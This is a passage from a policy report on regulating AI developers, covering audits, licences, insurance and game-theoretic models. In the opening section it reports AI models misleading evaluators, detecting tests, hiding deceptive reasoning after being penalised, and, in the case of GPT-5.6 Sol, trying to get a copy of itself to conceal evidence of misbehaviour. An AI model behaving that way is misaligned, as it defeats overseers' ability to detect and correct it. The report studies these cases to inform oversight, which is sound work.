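Volkswagen's software also detected when it was being tested, but people at the company had designed it to do so. An AI model can learn to mislead its evaluators without anyone intending it. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot hand that researchers trained to grasp an object. The researchers rewarded the hand when human judges thought it had succeeded, and it learned to look as though it was grasping the object.

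A fine can affect whether a developer reports a bad result, but it has no direct effect on a model. A developer that reports everything it knows can still submit a false safety case if its model has misled it. No employee could then warn the regulator, because nobody at the company would know. The developer is in the inspector's position in this case and, like the regulator, may want to find out how the model really behaves.

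The interests of the developer and the regulator can still diverge. Realistic tests are expensive, and a developer that fears a costly delay gains little by discovering a problem that nobody else would find. It may therefore leave its tests easy for the model to recognise. The regulator would then face a strategic model and a developer with little wish to expose it. Higher penalties for harm after release could help by giving the developer a reason to look harder for problems.

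Kovařík and colleagues consider several objections. One is that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or detect deception by examining a model's internal workings. They reply that nobody has shown this for future models, and that a model might learn to mislead such examinations. Another objection is that testing will fail completely for very advanced AI, so improving it creates false confidence. They find the evidence for this far from conclusive. They also warn against taking their simple models literally, since a company might conclude from the second row that it only needs more tests.

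By June 2026, METR had seen some of this behaviour in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about how the evaluation worked. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, because a company that detects open misbehaviour has a better chance of detecting something worse. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection, just as a plant that reports no incidents might have had none or might be hiding them.

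Developers can make the problem worse by training a model against the method they use to detect it. Kovařík and colleagues cite a model that OpenAI penalised for deceptive reasoning. The model learned to hide the signs of deception in its reasoning but kept the behaviour. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore advise developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express. The guidelines also recommend tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and setting a level at which the developer must stop.

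## Models and rules for AI developers who respond strategically

A hospital often buys a chatbot to answer patients' questions from a software company that has adapted a frontier developer's general-purpose model. A legislature that wants safer chatbots can regulate the software company, the developer or both. The choice matters because each company can leave safety work to the other.

### When one company's rule changes another's effort

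Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a regulator, a developer and a software company. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies, and the companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the model to a safety level β₀, and the software company raises it to β₁. In the simplest version, their profits are

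developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

software company: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²,

where δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. The costs are squared because each further improvement is more expensive than the last.

The table shows what the companies do when r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and they split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Software company's profit |
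|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the software company | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the software company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 for the software company | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the software company | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a minimum, the product would reach a safety level of 0.50. A minimum of 0.49 lowers this to 0.49, because the developer knows that the software company has to make up any shortfall, and so stops its own safety work. Stopping saves the developer 0.063 and loses it only 0.005 in revenue. A minimum of 0.38 does more damage, because safety falls to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 would have no effect, because the developer would lose more revenue by stopping than it saved.

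Laufer and colleagues prove that with these cost and revenue functions, some weak minimum for the software company backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as both get a share. A strict minimum for the software company alone raises safety, but the developer captures the profit, so the developer in this example would prefer a law that regulates only its customers.

With suitable minimums for both, each company earns more than it would without regulation. They couldn't get this result by agreement, because the software company would gain by cutting its effort once the developer had done its part. Regulation makes their commitments binding, which may be why some companies ask for it.

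The result depends on the developer moving first and being sure that the software company will obey. It also assumes that safer products earn more and that the regulator can measure safety perfectly. If the software company could fake its result, the product's safety could end up well below the minimum. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer cautions that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether to use liability, audits or taxes.

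*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfiring. In its model, one developer supplies several competing firms. The developer invests in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm, after which the firms make their own safety investments and compete for customers. A minimum standard for either the developer or the firms raises investment in safety, although a strict one could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining. The order of events may also matter. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after investing, so investing less can lower the fee, while the developer in the table has already fixed its share when it invests.

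Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Regulating AI applications could backfire, and legislators have reason to check for this, but the effect is not established because neither model has been fitted to data on how real developers behave.

### Paying auditors who have nothing to find

If a government pays auditors for each unsafe company they catch, good auditors can lose income by deterring companies from being unsafe. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) studies this problem in a model with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools. The companies see its choice and then race to bring a new AI system to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster.

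A careful auditor spends 1 on tools and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless one spends nothing and catches none. The government can't tell them apart. It can offer a bounty of 1.2 for catching an unsafe company, or it can pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back from any that lets an unsafe company through. The table shows the auditor's profit under each scheme.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: careful auditor | Bounty: careless auditor | Payment that can be withdrawn: careful auditor | Payment that can be withdrawn: careless auditor |
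|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, companies always do better by being careless. The other scheme makes care the better choice only in the last row, where companies adjust to the auditor, so it would fail if their conduct were fixed, whether safe or unsafe.

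Bova simulates auditors and companies that copy whoever is doing better. Bounties leave almost no careful auditors, and spending more on bounties doesn't help. Payments that can be withdrawn produce many careful auditors, but some stop investing in careful auditing after companies have behaved safely for a while, and unsafe companies can then return.

The scheme depends on the government discovering failures that auditors missed. Suppose it discovers only a share m of them. A careless auditor then keeps its payment the rest of the time, so for a payment g, carefulness pays better only if

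g × m > 1.

The payment has to exceed 2 if the government discovers half of the failures, and 20 if it discovers 5%. Failures that show up only in a rare disaster would make the scheme very expensive, and the auditors would often no longer exist when the government tried to recover its money.

Bova also finds that too much deterrence can be harmful, because when the risk of disaster is low, careful auditors slow down companies that society would prefer to move quickly. At the parameter values Bova studied, a detection rate of about 60% gave the best balance. A real government would have to choose the rate before it knew how dangerous the technology was.

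### Developers who decide whether to seek a licence

A regulator could also let developers judge for themselves whether they would pass. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer that knows how its system behaves and decides whether to pay an entry fee. A developer that enters picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets the highest price the developer can charge, depending on how the system performs on evidence the regulator collects. The regulator wants every compliant developer to enter and every non-compliant one to stay out.

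Suppose the fee is 15 and a developer can earn 250 if its system passes a test, and nothing otherwise. These are the fee and the cap in one of the paper's experiments. Entering is worthwhile if the chance of passing is above 15/250, or 6%. The unsafe system in the earlier example passed one test in five, so its developer would expect to earn 50 before the fee and would enter. If the regulator required three passes in a row, that developer would expect to earn only 2. The developer of a safe system that passes nine times in ten would still expect about 182.

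Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu can work perfectly for a rule if and only if the set of non-compliant behaviours is closed and convex. Roughly, this means that any random mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant.

Many natural rules fail this condition. Suppose a chatbot must answer safely more than 90% of the time in both English and Hindi. The table shows two chatbots that each break the rule, and a service that picks one of them at random for each question.

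| System | Safe answers in English | Safe answers in Hindi | Average | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 98% | 84% | 91% | No |
| Chatbot B | 84% | 98% | 91% | No |
| A or B at random | 91% | 91% | 91% | Yes |

The developer has passed without improving either chatbot. The same thing can happen with any checklist, even if the regulator could enforce each item perfectly on its own. Whether this is gaming depends on the purpose of the rule. The rule has worked if it was meant to ensure average safety, since Hindi speakers do get safe answers 91% of the time, but it has failed if it was meant to keep badly flawed chatbots away from users.

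The regulator could ban mixtures of banned systems, but that would also exclude an honest developer whose single chatbot scores 91% in both languages. It could instead set a minimum for the average score across the two languages, which mixing can't raise. But if the minimum were 90%, Chatbot A would pass on its own, even though it gives Hindi speakers unsafe answers 16% of the time.

In an experiment with software that classifies photographs of birds, the licence worked as intended. One system broke the rule by using the background to tell land birds from water birds, and it never earned back its fee. A compliant system reached the cap. But the theory assumes that developers know how their systems behave, care about average profit, and can't influence the evidence. If an AI model detects the regulator's test, its developer can earn a licence for behaviour that users will never see. Regulators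 also don't normally control what an AI company may charge, although, according to the paper, a schedule of penalties could replace the licence.

### Gaming between audits

A developer's behaviour may change after it gets a licence, so some laws require monitoring for as long as a system is in use. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) test ways of cheating this kind of monitoring. A company reports a number to an auditor in each of 12 rounds, and the auditor checks some of the reports. Both sides follow scripts fixed in advance. All the data are synthetic, and the benchmark gives neither side any payoffs, so it can show whether a way of cheating works but not whether a company would choose it.

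| Company's script | Auditor's policy | Result over 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates by 5 points in every round | Checks every third round | Caught after 2 rounds |
| Overstates only in rounds without a check | Checks on dates the company knows | Never caught |
| Overstates in every round | Checks on four secret random dates | Always caught, after 1.3 rounds on average |
| Guesses the secret dates and is honest on them | Checks on four secret random dates | Always caught, after 2.1 rounds on average |
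| Cuts its sample from 1,000 cases to 100 and overstates by 5 points | Checks every third round | Never caught |
| Cuts its sample in the same way | Also rejects samples below 500 | Caught after 2 rounds |

The small sample works because the auditor allows for chance. It accepts an error of up to

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the reported share and n the sample size. When p is 50%, this is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 for 100, so the 5-point overstatement no longer stands out. A minimum sample size closes this gap, but it also penalises an honest company with few users to sample.

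Secrecy works less well than the table suggests. The company that guesses the dates has to guess all four correctly, a 1 in 495 chance. A more cautious company could overstate in only one round, which the auditor would miss two times in three. Burnat and Davidson say that their two scripts for secret dates aren't a full analysis of what a company might do.

An auditor can keep the dates of its audits secret and still announce how thorough they will be. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that must remove a user's personal data from a trained model on request. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so the company has an incentive to do it badly. The auditor chooses how many tests to run. Lin and colleagues find that the auditor gets better value for its money by announcing this number than by hiding it, because the announcement commits it to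 running that many tests. Maschler's inspector gained in the same way from announcing the probability of a visit but not its date.

### What each rule prevents and what it leaves open

The table applies these results, and those of earlier sections, to eight arrangements for AI developers.

| Arrangement | Response it makes harder | Response it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audits | Publishing a safety policy and ignoring it all year | Preparing for the audit and relaxing afterwards |
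| Registry of auditors | Hiring an auditor nobody can trace | Hiring the most lenient auditor on the list |
| Voluntary accord | Refusing to act because rivals have promised nothing | Leaving when a promise becomes expensive |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Showing outsiders only the finished model | Restricting what evaluators see, or winning them over |
| Leniency for reported incidents | Hiding an incident to avoid a fine | Not looking for incidents |
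| Protection for whistleblowers | Silencing staff who know of a bad result | Telling fewer staff |
| Tests registered in advance | Repeating a test and reporting the best result | Rehearsing before registering |
| Compulsory insurance | Ignoring losses too large for the company to pay | Hiding risks from the insurer |

**Annual audits.** Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits starting in 2028, so nobody knows how developers will respond to them. A yearly audit suits a factory better than a company that releases a new model every three months. If the auditor examined only the current model, it would miss three of the year's four releases. The auditor could ask for records from randomly chosen weeks, which would make it harder for the company to behave well only at audit time.

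California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of auditors. Such a registry helps most if the state can remove an auditor for a false report. But it doesn't by itself make false reports easier to discover, and strict auditors can still lose clients.

**Voluntary promises.** The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. If breaking such a promise would cost a company $0.5 billion in lost reputation, the company will keep it while compliance costs $0.1 billion a year, but not if compliance means delaying a release at a cost of $1.5 billion. The accord is then weakest when a model turns out to be dangerous, because that is when a delay is most likely to be needed. It can still help companies that would act safely if they expected their rivals to do the same, and a public promise gives legislators a standard they could later make binding.

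Embedded evaluators could see failed tests, early versions of a model and disagreements among staff, none of which appear in a finished safety case. This would make it harder for a developer to present only favorable evidence. But the developer would still control the building and the computers, and often whether evaluators could publish. Boeing's authorized representatives had excellent access, but their warnings didn't reach the regulator. Evaluators would be more useful if they could contact the regulator directly, if their pay didn't depend on the developer, and if they had a right to report being refused access.

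**Leniency.** Waiving the fine may not be enough to get AI developers to report dangerous results. In the earlier example, reporting a dangerous result cost the developer $1.5 billion in delay, while hiding it cost $0.54 billion on average if the regulator had a 20% chance of finding out. The regulator would have to cut the cost of the delay by almost two-thirds, perhaps by allowing limited use under close supervision. This is harder to grant than a smaller fine because the public bears some of the risk.

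Whistleblowers can reduce the need for such concessions by raising the chance of discovery. If staff independently exposed 45% of hidden results, the chance in the same example would rise from 20% to 1 − 0.8 × 0.55, or 56%, which is high enough that the developer would do better to report honestly. A developer could respond by limiting test results to a few senior people, but then its engineers couldn't fix faults they didn't know about.

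Registering tests makes missing results visible, but a developer can try out a test informally and register it only when the developer expects to pass. The regulator could require the developer to log every run above a certain size, or add questions to the test that the developer hasn't seen. Neither measure helps if the test is too easy from the start, so someone other than the developer should approve the test and count the attempts.

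### Insurance against AI disasters

A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of paying for a disaster may not make it careful enough. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $0.5 billion. A precaution that costs $0.6 billion a year would halve the chance of disaster. It would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion a year but the developer's expected loss by only $0.25 billion, so the developer wouldn't take it.

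If the law made the developer insure against the full $200 billion, an insurer that covered its expected costs would charge about $2 billion a year, or $1 billion if the developer took the precaution. The developer would then take it. But this works only if the insurer can check whether the precaution is in place. If the insurer charged the same premium either way, the developer would save nothing by being careful, and insurance would weaken the incentive it already had. The insurer would then face the same moral hazard problem as the regulator.

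In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect customers, require safety measures as a condition of cover, leave customers to pay part of each loss, and fund safety research. But they have also undercharged for risk to win business, and have encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the customer, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent them.

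Trout doubts that a suitable market would form on its own and recommends a narrow legal requirement. A single specialised insurer would cover the few major developers against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, it would be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters, which would give it a reason to want them inspected, and the developers' staff would know what to look for. However, rivals may not want to reveal their secrets to each other, and they might agree to inspect one another leniently.

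The proposal would bar a developer from using a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Otherwise the developer could meet the requirement while keeping the risk itself. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which could benefit if more developers had to buy cover, though he says it didn't fund the research. Pricing is the hardest part of the proposal, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a 1% chance.

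### The case for a lighter touch

Much of this report's evidence comes from regulators that watch hundreds or thousands of firms. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could have staff at each one and deal with the same managers for years. Bianco's repeated game suggests that cooperation can last under these conditions. But some remedies are less suited to a small industry. When Bova reduced the number of AI companies in the model from 50 to about 10, payments to auditors had a weaker effect.

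Developers also have their own reasons to be careful. A hospital won't keep buying a chatbot that harms its patients. In Tsoy's model, the developer gains from safety even when its own reputation doesn't suffer, because its customers will pay more for safer AI. It may still invest too little in safety, since it doesn't receive the full benefit. The incentive is weaker for disasters. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the whole industry's reputation. If an accident would cost the AI industry $100 billion in lost business, a developer with a fifth of the market would take only about $20 billion of that into account.

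Uncertain measurement is a stronger reason for caution. When results are as uncertain as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a large penalty for a wrong estimate would often fall on an honest developer. Companies would then have a reason to make vague claims, run fewer tests and let lawyers write their safety cases. METR learned of some of the model's worst behaviour because OpenAI told it. Regulators can protect such candour by punishing concealment but not honest errors. They have to tell the two apart to do this, and records of what staff knew at the time would help.

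Strict rules can also protect large companies from competition. If an audit costs $5 million, the expense is negligible for a developer with $40 billion in revenue but takes a tenth of the revenue of one with $50 million. An entry fee like the one in Singh and colleagues' model has the same effect on a small developer that can't afford to gamble on a test. Exempting small companies avoids this, but gives a company near the size limit a reason to stay just below it or to move risky work to a smaller partner.

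These arguments support rules that are cheap to follow honestly and that reward disclosure. They give less support to relying on developers' goodwill, because developers have the most incentive to hide their worst results. Banks also care about their reputations, but they still understated their risks when doing so reduced the capital they had to hold.

### When no audit can establish the risk

An auditor with full access to a model may still be unable to tell whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. More frequent audits or higher fines for false estimates don't solve this problem, but the regulator can still act on what it can observe.

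The regulator can **restrict by default**, limiting what a model may do until the developer has shown that it is safe enough, as with a pessimistic default value. Singh and colleagues' licences put the burden of proof on the developer in this way. However, safe models face the same limits as dangerous ones if neither developer can produce convincing evidence. The regulator therefore needs to decide how much lost benefit it will accept, and should expect developers to press for a weaker standard of proof.

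A regulator can also require precautions it can check. An inspector may not know how likely a model is to escape from its computer system, but can see whether that system has an internet connection and whether anyone has rehearsed shutting it down. But developers could treat these requirements as a checklist, as offshore drillers did before Deepwater Horizon. Unannounced exercises are harder to game than documents because staff have to carry out the precaution in front of the inspector.

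A limited release can provide evidence about common failures. If 3,000 independent uses produce no serious incident, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This provides almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in ten million uses, or about whether the model will still behave well when it has more freedom. The limits on the release should therefore keep the worst outcome tolerable even if the estimate is wrong.

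The regulator could also hold a bond from a developer or auditor for ten years and keep it if a failure came to light that they should have reported. Unlike a fine, the bond would still be available if the company went bankrupt. Evidence of a suppressed test or an ignored warning could be enough to forfeit it. Forfeiture shouldn't depend on a disaster, since most dangerous models might never cause one.

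Finally, the regulator can compare what a developer reports with what it does, as researchers did with German banks' risk estimates and interest rates. A developer might tell the regulator that its model can't break into computers, while forbidding its own staff to run the model on the company network. The regulator could ask why without measuring the model's abilities. To make its conduct match its report, the developer would have to lift the ban and accept some of the risk it was denying.
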